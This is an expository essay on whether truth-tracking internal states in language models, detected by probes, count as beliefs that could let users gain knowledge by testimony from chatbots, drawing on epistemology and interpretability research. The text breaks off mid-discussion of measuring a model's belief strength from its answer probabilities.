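# Whether truth-tracking states inside language models count as beliefs that can support knowledge by testimony

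## The argument that a machine without beliefs cannot pass on knowledge

Many people now look things up by asking chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models. Suppose a woman taking simvastatin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, asks a chatbot whether she can drink grapefruit juice. The chatbot answers that she should not, and she believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether she has gained knowledge, as she would have from a good pharmacist, or only a belief that happens to be true.

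It is certainly true that people taking simvastatin should avoid grapefruit juice. The drug's label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, which is approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes this instruction because the juice can raise the level of the drug in the blood and may increase the risk of muscle damage. The FDA's page for patients, *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix*, explains the mechanism. An enzyme in the small intestine, CYP3A4, helps break down many drugs before they reach the blood. Grapefruit juice can block the enzyme, so more of the drug enters the blood and it stays in the body longer.

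The woman will avoid the juice whether she knows this or merely believes it. On the view of testimony that creates the problem, however, the difference affects whether she can pass on knowledge. If she tells her brother, who takes the same drug, he can come to know it from her only if she knows it herself. So if she gained no knowledge from the chatbot, neither he nor anyone he tells gains any by relying on her word.

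To the user, getting an answer from a chatbot looks like any other case of asking and being told. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, compares two very similar cases. In one, somebody asks a friend who the 39th US president was and believes the reply, "Jimmy Carter". In the other, the same person asks ChatGPT and believes the same reply. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), people in ordinary conversation with chatbots do treat the answers as things somebody has told them. They argue back, get annoyed at evasions and cite the answers to others. Researchers and developers may be more guarded and treat the output as data to check. The doubt about whether the user gains knowledge arises because the answer comes from a chatbot rather than a person.

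### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to continue text. As DuVall (2026) describes in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, they feed it immense amounts of human writing, and it works by predicting the next word, or more exactly the next token, a small chunk of text. At each point in the training text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. After enough of these adjustments, the network can plausibly continue almost any kind of text, including drug leaflets.

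A network that has completed only this stage is a poor assistant, and might follow the woman's question with three more questions, as a page from a health forum would. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) describes the two stages that usually come next. Developers train the network on a small, carefully chosen set of example dialogues, then apply preference optimization, which makes the kinds of answer that raters prefer more probable and other kinds less so. Šekrst traced the chatbot's standard denial that it is conscious through this process, and found that it was almost absent from the vast initial training text but very common in the example dialogues. So a chatbot can produce a sentence mainly because of the late, small stage of training. The grapefruit warning probably comes mainly from the initial text, since leaflets, pharmacy websites and medical papers often repeat it.

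When the woman sends her question, the program cuts it into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list at every position in the text, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. The list a layer computes at a given position is called an *activation*. The network uses the final activation at the last position to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "You should", for instance, "avoid" might get 70 per cent and "not" 20 per cent (the figures are invented). The program picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next. The basic loop has no separate step for comparing the sentence with the facts about simvastatin.

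The sentence is still connected to those facts. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) points out that human text carries the effects of earlier observation and correction, and that training can preserve some of those effects. Pharmacologists measured drug levels in the blood, regulators changed the labels, other people wrote about it, and the network learned from what they wrote. But if new research overturned the grapefruit warning tomorrow, the change could not reach the output of a model working from its training alone until somebody retrained it or gave it access to fresh records. Many chatbots can now search the web before answering, so the text the model is continuing may include the words of the label, but the same loop turns that text into an answer.

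Researchers can read the activations off while the model is running, and for this reason the dispute about machine belief has an experimental side. Their main tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read some property off a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher collects statements whose truth is already settled, such as "Simvastatin lowers cholesterol" and "Simvastatin raises cholesterol", and labels each as true or false. She runs every statement through the model and records the activation at a chosen layer, often at the last token. Call this list of numbers h. In the simplest case the probe then calculates a score,

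s = w · h + b,

which means that it multiplies each number in h by a weight of its own from the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A score above zero counts as "true" and a score below zero as "false". Training the probe means finding the w and b that sort the labelled statements best, and the test is how well the same w and b sort statements that played no part in the training. If they do it well, w marks out a *truth direction*, a direction in the space of possible activations along which true and false statements separate. The probe is the researcher's own addition, however, and the model produces the same text whether or not anyone attaches one. A successful probe therefore shows that information about truth is present in the activations, and leaves open whether the model relies on it when it answers.

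### Belief, knowledge and being told

A belief here is a state that represents a proposition as true and guides what its holder says, infers and does. The woman's belief about grapefruit juice guides her when she answers her brother's question, infers that a grapefruit cocktail is also a bad idea, and walks past the juice in the shop.

Knowledge requires more than this. It is traditionally defined as justified true belief, and the computer scientist Robin Hill also starts from this definition in an article on chatbots in Communications of the ACM. To know that simvastatin and grapefruit juice do not mix, the woman must believe it, it must be true, and she must have *justification*, which means roughly that her evidence makes the belief reasonable. If she believed it only because of a horoscope, her belief would be true but not justified. Most philosophers think these three conditions are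 not enough. Suppose she picks up the leaflet for a different drug, mistakes it for her own, and reads a grapefruit warning there. Her belief is true and she has a decent reason for it, but she is right by accident. Philosophers have proposed many ways to exclude such accidents. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard definitions, worked out versions that could apply to language models, and found that researchers in language processing often use the word "know" in ways that fit none of them consistently.

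In philosophy, *testimony* means any ordinary act of telling someone something, in speech or writing. *Testimonial knowledge* is knowledge that someone gains by accepting what a speaker says because the speaker says it. Most people learn almost everything they know about history and medicine this way, as well as their own date of birth.

Philosophers have long disputed what justifies a hearer in accepting what she is told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out three main positions. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The woman might have such reasons if she had often checked the chatbot's answers against her own observations. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that she has a right to believe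 what she hears unless something counts against it. Hybrid views combine elements of both. On one such view, the hearer needs only weaker reasons of her own, but the speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter. Reductionists and non-reductionists agree that the hearer must have no undefeated *defeater*. A defeater is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have, and it is undefeated if nothing else she has to go on cancels it. A news report that this chatbot regularly gets drug interactions wrong would be a defeater.

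Neither reductionism nor non-reductionism, as stated here, makes the hearer's justification depend on what the speaker believes. On either account, the woman could be reasonable in accepting the chatbot's answer, though it would still be open whether she knows. Some philosophers hold a stricter view, on which a hearer inherits her justification from the speaker, so that the evidence supporting the speaker's belief comes to support hers too. On this view, a speaker with no beliefs would have no such justification to pass on, so even whether the woman is reasonable to accept the answer would be in doubt.

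### The argument in steps

With these notions in place, the case against the woman's knowledge is short.

1. A hearer gains testimonial knowledge only from a speaker who knows the thing in question.
2. Knowing something requires believing it.
3. Language models do not believe anything.
4. So nobody gains testimonial knowledge from a language model.

The argument is valid, meaning that if steps 1 to 3 are true, step 4 must be true. It assumes that the speaker is the model, rather than the company that runs it or the people who wrote its training text.

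Step 1 is the *speaker knowledge requirement*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists well over a dozen works defending it, including some by Tyler Burge, Alvin Plantinga and Timothy Williamson. One of the main reasons for holding it is an analogy with memory. People cannot remember what they never knew, because memory only preserves what was already there. On this view, testimony likewise only passes knowledge from one person to another and cannot create it. Ordinary judgement also gives the requirement some support. If the woman's neighbour had guessed that grapefruit was a problem and presented the guess as fact, most people would hesitate to say that the woman now knew it. Matteo Baggio raises the same worry about AI more broadly, asking whether systems that have no knowledge or understanding of their own can still generate them in their users. The principles behind this doubt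 are called counter-closure principles, and they share the idea that a process cannot produce knowledge unless knowledge went into it.

Step 2 follows from the traditional definition of knowledge, which requires belief. It would also follow from most of the revised definitions philosophers have proposed, because these usually tighten the conditions a belief must meet but still require belief.

Opinion is divided on step 3, the one that concerns machines. DuVall cites Camila Hernandez Flowerman, who argues that language models are incapable of belief and therefore of knowledge, and Ocean Cangelosi, who argues that an AI system can have knowledge because knowledge does not require conscious experience. Hill, in Communications of the ACM, leans towards the first view, arguing that a chatbot does not "keep track" of information about the world as a database does. But Hill expressly leaves aside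 how the models process their text, and probes are meant to test whether anything in that processing keeps track of the truth. The first view may still turn out to be correct, but an argument that leaves out the activations cannot settle the matter.

Philosophers have also given reasons other than lack of belief for denying that machines can testify. Iizuka reports that some require a testifier to have certain intentions towards the hearer, and others require a testifier to be able to bear responsibility. In the abstract of a 2023 talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group*, the speaker called chatbot output "fake testimony" because it mimics an intentional act of communication without being one. These objections would stand even if language models had beliefs.

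It is easy to mistake the four-step argument for a complaint about errors. Chatbots do make things up, and a woman who relied on one that was often wrong would have a more ordinary problem. But a careful user can do better than her source, as Iizuka shows with a small calculation. Let a be the probability that the chatbot's statement is true, and b the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement is true, given that she accepts it, is

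ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With a chatbot that is right only 60 per cent of the time and a user who judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93 per cent. Iizuka does not claim that real users are this good at catching a chatbot's mistakes, and nobody should assume it. But the argument would still apply if they were. It implies that even a chatbot that had never been wrong about a drug could not give the woman testimonial knowledge if it had no beliefs.

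Anyone who thinks she does learn something from the answer therefore has to say where the argument goes wrong, or what kind of learning is compatible with it. Rejecting a step would not prove that she knows, since she could still lack justification or be right by luck, but it would remove this objection.

There are three responses to the argument. One can deny step 3 by counting a truth-tracking state inside the model as a belief. Such a state varies with whether a proposition is true and would have been different had the truth been different. One can deny step 1, as Jennifer Lackey does with the case of a teacher who does not believe the theory of evolution that her pupils learn from her. Or one can accept the conclusion and say that the woman learns from the chatbot as she learns the temperature from a thermometer, by relying on an instrument rather than on anyone's word.

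## What it is for an internal state to track truth

Anyone who credits a language model with beliefs needs to find something inside it that responds to whether a statement is true. Philosophers call this *tracking*, and the best-known definition comes from Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*. Nozick wanted to know what separates knowledge from a belief that happens to be true, and proposed two conditions on how the belief would have varied. If a person believes some true proposition p, the belief tracks the truth when

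- were p false, the person would not believe it (*sensitivity*), and
- were p true, the person would believe it (*adherence*).

Adherence requires that the person would also believe p in slightly different situations where p is still true. It therefore requires more than that p is true and the person actually believes it.

Whether models have beliefs is still open, so for a model the conditions have to apply to internal states. Suppose a state becomes active when a model processes the sentence "People taking simvastatin should avoid grapefruit juice". The state is sensitive if it would have been inactive had the juice been safe with simvastatin. It is adherent if it would still have been active in slightly different circumstances where the juice was unsafe, for example if the training text had included fewer pharmacy websites. Only situations close to the actual one count, so a state may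 track the truth even if a worldwide conspiracy of pharmacologists would have made it active when the sentence was false.

Sensitivity alone is too weak. Nozick describes a man floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain so that he believes he is floating in a tank. Had he not been there, he would not have believed it, so the belief is sensitive. But the psychologists could just as easily have given him some other belief, so he does not know where he is. A second case, due to Gilbert Harman, matters more for language models because they learn almost entirely from text. Somebody kills a dictator, and the newspapers report the death and then all falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Had he read them, he would have given up the belief, like everyone else, so it fails adherence.

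### Safety, reliability and information

Nozick's conditions concern what a person would believe if a given fact did or did not hold. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard instead propose a condition on whether a belief would be true if the person held it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains that a belief is *safe* if its holder could not easily have held it falsely. A belief can be safe or sensitive without being both, although safety resembles sensitivity in reverse. For example, a woman might correctly believe that her temperature is 38 degrees because an unreliable thermometer happens to give the right reading. Had her temperature been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it. Her belief is sensitive, but it is not safe, because the thermometer could easily have given her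 a wrong reading.

A model could pass the sensitivity test for an equally poor reason. If grapefruit juice were harmless with simvastatin, hardly anyone would have written about taking them together. A state that responds only to familiar sentences would then be inactive for the claim that the combination is harmful, as sensitivity requires. But the same state would also activate for a familiar falsehood, so a researcher has to test it on other sentences too.

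Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. A belief can meet this standard without tracking the particular truth it concerns at all. For example, a state that activated for every warning on every drug label would be highly reliable, because nearly all those warnings are true, but it would activate just as readily for a mistaken one.

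Carrying information can be weaker still. Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* gives the example of a tree stump whose twenty rings indicate that the tree is twenty years old. The rings carried this information before anyone counted them. They also come close to tracking the tree's age, since a younger tree would have had fewer rings. Yet nobody thinks the stump believes anything. But the rings respond to only a few facts about one tree, while a truth-tracking state in a model would have to respond to truth in sentences about cities, drugs and sums alike.

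Most signs are also less reliable than tree rings. On Dretske's strict account, a sign carries the information that something is so only if the sign makes it certain. Kraemer (2015), in *Natural probabilistic information*, reports the doubt that nature contains many such signs. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, requires only that the sign change the probability of something, given what is already known. By this standard, a dark sky carries information about rain, even though rain often doesn't follow.

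### How much an active state reveals

Suppose that a state is active for 95 per cent of true statements and 10 per cent of false ones (the figures are invented). Take 1,000 statements, half of them true. The state will be active for 475 of the 500 true statements and 50 of the 500 false ones. Of the 525 statements that activate it, 475 are true, which is about 90 per cent. Now suppose that only one statement in five is true. The state will be active for 190 of the 200 true statements and 80 of the 800 false ones, so only 190 in 270, or about 70 per cent, of the statements that activate it are true. In general, if q is the proportion of true statements, the probability that a statement is true, given an active state, is

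0.95q / (0.95q + 0.10(1 − q)).

The state is the same in both cases. It carries information by Scarantino's standard because it raises the probability of truth, from 50 to 90 per cent in one case and from 20 to 70 in the other. It does not carry information by Dretske's strict standard in either case. A reliabilist would first have to decide which mix of statements to count. Someone who asks a chatbot mainly about health rumours may be much nearer to the one-in-five case than someone who asks about common prescriptions.

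How well a state tracks truth also depends on where researchers set the threshold for counting it as "active". *Social Priors* (2026) measured a truth direction in 15 models. When the threshold let 1 per cent of false statements pass, half the true ones passed too (the median across the models). When it let 5 per cent of false statements pass, 76 per cent of the true ones did. If one statement in five is true, an active state is about 93 per cent likely to be right under the strict threshold and about 79 per cent under the looser one. The strict threshold therefore improves something like sensitivity but reduces adherence, because the state misses half the truths.

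Rates like these do not show whether the state tracks any particular truth, because its errors may not be random. If the 10 per cent of false statements that activate it are all popular myths, the state could be highly accurate about chemistry but wrong about every myth.

### When the weights are fixed

Sensitivity requires that a state would have been different had the fact been different. A state in a language model can meet this condition even though the network's *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed afterward and do not respond to later changes in the world. For example, the effect of grapefruit juice on the enzyme CYP3A4 is a standing fact of chemistry, so the nearest situation in which the juice does not block the enzyme is one in which it never did. The training text would then have contained no warning, and training would have produced different weights. If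 those weights would have left the state inactive, it is sensitive.

The state may fail to track recent changes. Suppose the model's training ended a year ago, and consider the true sentence "The simvastatin label currently warns against grapefruit juice". The nearest situation in which it is false may well be one in which the FDA removed the warning last month. The removal would have come too late to affect the weights, so the state would still be active. In that case the state fails sensitivity for this sentence, even if it passes for the chemistry. Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is a close parallel. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so someone who looks at it now gets the right time by luck. A sailor who has had no news for a year has the same problem as the model. Web search helps only if the state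 responds to the retrieved text.

Sensitivity of this kind depends on two links, from the facts to the text and from the text to the state. Researchers can't change the facts of pharmacology, but they can change the text. *Social Priors* trained copies of a model, each on texts describing one of four worlds, and then scored claims about every world along a truth direction. That direction had been found using sentences about cities and Spanish translations, which had nothing to do with the worlds. The experimenters measured how much higher a copy scored the claims of its own world than those of the other three. They also negated the claims, which should lower the score for a copy's own world and raise it for the others. This tests the second link directly, but it can't test the first, because the experimenters invented the worlds.

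The counterfactual test cannot be applied to mathematical truths, because there is no possible situation in which 42 × 17 is anything but 714. Nozick accepted this limit on sensitivity. Pritchard, working within the safety approach, tests the method of forming the belief instead of the proposition believed. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and the result is the multiplication. The belief is necessarily true, but it is not knowledge, because the same method could easily have led the person to believe the division, which is wrong. The equivalent test for a model is to give it many equations, some right and some wrong. A state that is equally active for "42 × 17 = 714" and "42 × 17 = 724" is not tracking the multiplication.

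### Truth and its correlates

Even a state that sorts the test sentences perfectly may be responding to something that only correlates with truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), whose own probes failed on simple negations, list properties that a probe could detect instead, such as being true and commonly believed, being true and written in the style of Wikipedia, or being either true or asserted in textbooks. On ordinary test sentences, any of these would give almost the same results as truth.

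A sentence can be false even if people often say it, it sounds plausible, or a trusted author would write it. People often say that humans have five senses, and Levinstein and Herrmann found this among the "true" sentences in a published dataset, but physiologists also count balance and the sense of where one's limbs are. "People taking pravastatin should avoid grapefruit juice" sounds plausible to anyone who knows about simvastatin, a closely related drug. But it is bad advice, because CYP3A4, the enzyme that grapefruit juice inhibits, plays little part in breaking down pravastatin. A trusted author can also be wrong. Before anyone had tested simvastatin with grapefruit juice, a careful pharmacologist would have seen no reason to warn against combining them.

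To find out which property a state follows, a researcher needs sentences that cross truth with the correlate:

| Sentence | True? | Widely said? |
|---|---|---|
| People taking simvastatin should avoid grapefruit juice | yes | yes |
| Humans have only five senses | no | yes |
| 4,817 × 63 = 303,471 | yes | no |
| 4,817 × 63 = 303,481 | no | no |

A state that tracks truth and a state that tracks what people widely say should both be active for the grapefruit warning. Only the first should be active for the correct multiplication, and only the second for the claim about the senses. We can't distinguish the two states using the warning alone, so a model's success with the woman's question is poor evidence that it contains a truth-tracking state.

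The wording of a sentence is easier to rule out as a correlate of truth than the presence of a negation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording, and none of the model's activations, did little better than guessing on most datasets of true and false statements. In one test, where the training sentences compared sizes and the test sentences were Spanish translations, the classifier got 49 per cent right and the published probes got 97 per cent, so those probes were detecting more than wording. For negation, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7 of one model, an early layer, a direction that depends on negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation, against 10 per cent for a direction that does not.

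Neither result rules out that the internal state tracks common belief instead of truth. Common belief is harder to separate from truth because researchers label sentences as true or false using the same reference works that shape what people believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that its probes may not measure truth, since models learn largely by imitating human text.

### Whether predicting text leads to tracking truth

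Some critics, including two discussed by Levinstein and Herrmann, think a system trained only to predict text could not track truth at all. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that such a model only predicts which words are likely to come next, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

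Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this overlooks the difference between a goal and the means to it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still forms beliefs about companies, because accurate ones help her make money. Similarly, distinguishing truth from falsehood might help a network predict the next word. For example, knowing how grapefruit juice affects drugs would help in predicting the next line of a pharmacology paper. They recognise that this argument establishes only a possibility. Philosophers have described environments in which accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, bring no advantage, so Levinstein and Herrmann regard the question as largely empirical.

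Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out one way in which truth could be useful for prediction. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. Their evidence from news articles is weak, because the labels they used record whether an article presents an event as having happened, and an article can truthfully report that something did not happen. Their artificial example is clearer. Each training sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In a proportion ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A network that can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading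 will predict the second attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, it saves

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

on that prediction. This is a whole bit if half the sequences are true, and only 0.08 of a bit if 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, small networks learned to separate true from false. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and a truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

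Llama 3, a full-sized model from Meta, also behaved as the hypothesis predicts. After two false sentences, it gave the correct answer to a factual question a probability about four and a half times lower than after true ones. But in the artificial sequences, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, so a network would gain just as much by tracking agreement with the majority of the text.

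One could still object that prediction rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of this objection by training small networks on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each network's score was the probability it gave the correct answer, as a share of the total it gave to that answer and all the wrong answers the error-making program could produce. A network that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, the largest network in the main experiment scored 59 per cent, and the smaller ones showed no preference for the correct answer. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, none of the networks showed that preference. Frequency had a large effect in this case.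 When the false rule produced 80 per cent of the solutions, the network preferred the false answer in 90 per cent of pairs.

Krestnikov concludes that, in these settings, training offers no inherent "truth compass". The networks did slightly favor the true rule over one false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication, and Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that networks favor truth more strongly as the false rule gets more complicated. The largest networks he tested had about 3 billion weights, and he makes no claims about commercial models. He also measured only the networks' predictions and did not examine their internal states. A network that gives equal probability to a true rule and a false one may still have an internal state that distinguishes them, but prediction alone would give it no basis for treating either as the true one.

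An experiment could decide between the two accounts by training a model on text in which the majority is wrong but evidence of the truth remains. For example, the text could include articles that all call grapefruit juice harmless, along with tables of blood tests in which simvastatin levels rise after people drink it. If a state followed the tables rather than the articles, it would be tracking the truth rather than what people say. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a simpler test, which is to describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones and ask about the statement that the ball drawn is purple. The right probability is 0.4, and there is no common opinion about that urn to copy. Another test is to change the author of the text. A good predictor must continue a flat-Earth pamphlet differently from an astronomy textbook, but a state that tracks whether the Earth is flat should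 be the same in both.

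## What belief requires beyond tracking truth

A truth-tracking state inside a language model is not automatically a belief. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room. Its column would stand lower in a colder room, and within its range the reading is nearly always right, but nobody thinks it believes the room is 20 degrees. Beliefs also often fail to track the truth. A man who trusts his horoscope may believe that Thursday will bring him money, and he would believe it even if no money were coming.

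Giving the thermometer something to control does not seem to be enough either. A thermostat turns on the boiler when the reading drops below 18 degrees, and few people would say it believes the room is cold. Its reading always has the same effect, whereas what the woman's belief about grapefruit juice and simvastatin makes her do depends on what else she believes and what she wants. The belief stops her ordering a cocktail only if she realises the cocktail contains grapefruit. If she wanted to damage her muscles, the same belief would lead her to drink the juice.

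Philosophers disagree about what belief requires beyond tracking truth. Some look for a state inside the system that plays this flexible role. Others look only at behaviour and ask whether beliefs best explain it. A third group asks whether the state is supposed to be true.

### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Economists can measure a person's belief by paying for it. They ask for a probability x that some statement is true, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. Someone whose real degree of belief is p can expect to receive

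p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²),

which is largest when x = p. A person who is 80 per cent sure can expect 84 cents for saying 0.8 and only 80 cents for saying 1, so it pays to be honest.

This doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) therefore suggest looking inside the model. Researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. They propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

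An accurate state is mostly right about things the model ought to know. A state that was active for "Simvastatin raises cholesterol" as often as for "Simvastatin lowers cholesterol" would not be accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion because beliefs are supposed to explain why models perform so well. If the state were often wrong and the model answered correctly anyway, something else would have to explain its answers. They also compare the criterion to how we interpret someone whose language we don't know. We start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

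Accuracy is an imperfect test of belief because people can have well-founded beliefs that are false. Suppose a developer trained a model only on forged leaflets that call grapefruit juice harmless. The model's state would be wrong about the juice, but a person who had read only those leaflets would believe them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that one could instead ask whether the state fits the model's evidence. They prefer accuracy because it is much easier to find out what is true than to work out what a model should have concluded from most of the internet.

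Coherence means that the state roughly obeys logic. If it is active for a statement, it should be inactive for the negation, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. If the state comes in degrees, the degrees should obey the laws of probability. One definition of knowledge requires believing everything that follows from a statement and nothing that contradicts it. Fierro and colleagues concluded that, by this definition, a small version of Llama 3 did not know that platypuses are mammals, because it answered that they are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. This definition is far too strict for people, many of whom would give the same three answers. Herrmann and Levinstein require only approximate coherence.

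They also require the state to work for compound statements. A state that is active for exactly the false statements would pass the negation test, since exactly one of a statement and its negation is false. But it would be active for "Simvastatin lowers cholesterol and Paris is in Spain" and inactive for "Simvastatin lowers cholesterol". If this state counted as belief, the model would believe two things together while disbelieving one of them, which is incoherent.

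A state is uniform if it can be read in the same way whatever the subject. A model would fail this criterion if its activations represented truth about cities along one direction and truth about drugs along another, or along the same direction reversed. Uniformity has the least to do with belief itself. If a person's brain stored her beliefs about drugs differently from her beliefs about cities, she would still have both. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the requirement is pragmatic. In their view, a model that tracked truth differently in each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use what they had learned about cities to find out what it believed about drugs.

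Finally, the model must use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, when it generates text. This is the *use condition*. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain how a state could seem to represent something without meeting this condition. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes identified from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned the rules during their own training and computed the board from that list. In that case, the network might not have represented the board. To check, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

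A researcher can do the same with truth by shifting the activation for the grapefruit warning from the "true" side to the "false" side and checking whether the model's answers get worse. The result is harder to interpret than in Othello, because a belief has no fixed effect on what its holder says. A truthful chatbot that came to believe the juice was harmless would recommend it, while a chatbot with the same belief that was trying to deceive the woman would warn her against it. So the researcher needs some idea of the model's aims before she can tell whether it is using the state as a belief.

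No single criterion is enough, because a state can meet any one of them without being a belief:

| Criterion | What a state could respond to and still meet it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether a statement is true and easy to check online |
| Coherence | Whether a statement would be true in an imaginary world where grapefruit juice is harmless |
| Uniformity | How often people say something, whatever the subject |
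| Use | Whether a noun is plural, which makes the model write "are" instead of "is" |

Requiring all four criteria together rules out most of these states, but perhaps not every state that only resembles a belief. A model could rely on a state that responds to what most people say, and that state could be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and the same for every subject. This possibility matters when interpreting claims that real models meet the criteria. For example, *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) finds that several models do at least moderately well on them.

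### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein require a believer to have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They reach a much firmer conclusion about the representations than about the dispositions.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do well on all the leading theories of what makes an internal state a representation. Informational theories, such as Dretske's, require the state to carry information about the world, which is what successful probes detect. Jerry Fodor added that the state must have effects, as the edited board positions in Othello-GPT did, and that representations must combine roughly as they do in ordinary reasoning. For the last requirement, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned to add the way one adds hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorised the examples,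 but after much more training it had learned a general method, in effect placing the numbers around a circle and adding along it.

Structural theories require the relations between states to mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. GPT-3, which had only processed text, could do something like this with colours. When researchers gave it the numerical colour codes for some reds, it could predict the codes for blues.

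According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on what it evolved to do. A toad's visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this response caught more flies, so the response represents such objects. A language model did not evolve, but training keeps the weights that reduce its errors. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is similar enough to evolution. Mutations are random and the adjustments in training are not, but evolution and training both favour what works.

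Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models represent the world "quite strong", but also list results that point the other way. Some models that had learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A", and Othello-GPT may choose its moves partly by thousands of one-off rules. Even combined with these theories, the evidence does not establish belief, because a network can represent a board, a colour or a drug interaction without taking any statement about it to be true, just as a novelist can picture a poisoning that never happened. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that belief may also require the model to tag statements as true or false and to use the tag in deciding what to write. They regard the evidence on whether models do this as unsettled.

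Goldstein and Levinstein reach only a tentative conclusion about whether language models act. Some models control robot arms, and even a chatbot that only produces text may act, since a person who could communicate only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein also point to experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the responder, an early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers as the proposer. Coding agents are stronger evidence because they divide a task into steps, write and test the code, and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass.

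Goldstein and Levinstein then give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goals, the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its training may have given it a patchwork of shallow tendencies instead of unified aims. The first two reasons seem weak, because an employee told to restock a shelf still has beliefs about the shelf, and so does someone who will forget it by tomorrow. The third is more serious, because it is hard to say what a system believes if nothing consistent explains its behavior.

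### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

*Interpretationists*, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system believes something if the best way to explain and predict its behaviour is to treat it as a more or less rational agent with that belief, whatever goes on inside it. Robert Stalnaker's version explicitly links belief to desire. On his account, to believe that grapefruit juice is dangerous is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the juice were dangerous and one's other beliefs were true.

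The best argument for this view comes from ordinary life. People have successfully explained each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires for thousands of years, knowing almost nothing about the brain for most of that time. If neurologists found that the woman's brain worked in some completely unexpected way, we would still think she had a view about grapefruit juice, and we would conclude that they had learned something about how people believe things.

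But an interpretationist needs some way to measure what a model believes from its output. The simplest is to ask it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, who are not interpretationists themselves, define the strength of a model's belief by the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Take the question "Is it the case that people on simvastatin should avoid grapefruit juice?" Add up the probabilities of every way of saying yes, and call the total A. Do the same for every way of saying no, and call it D. The strength of the belief is then

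A / (A + D).

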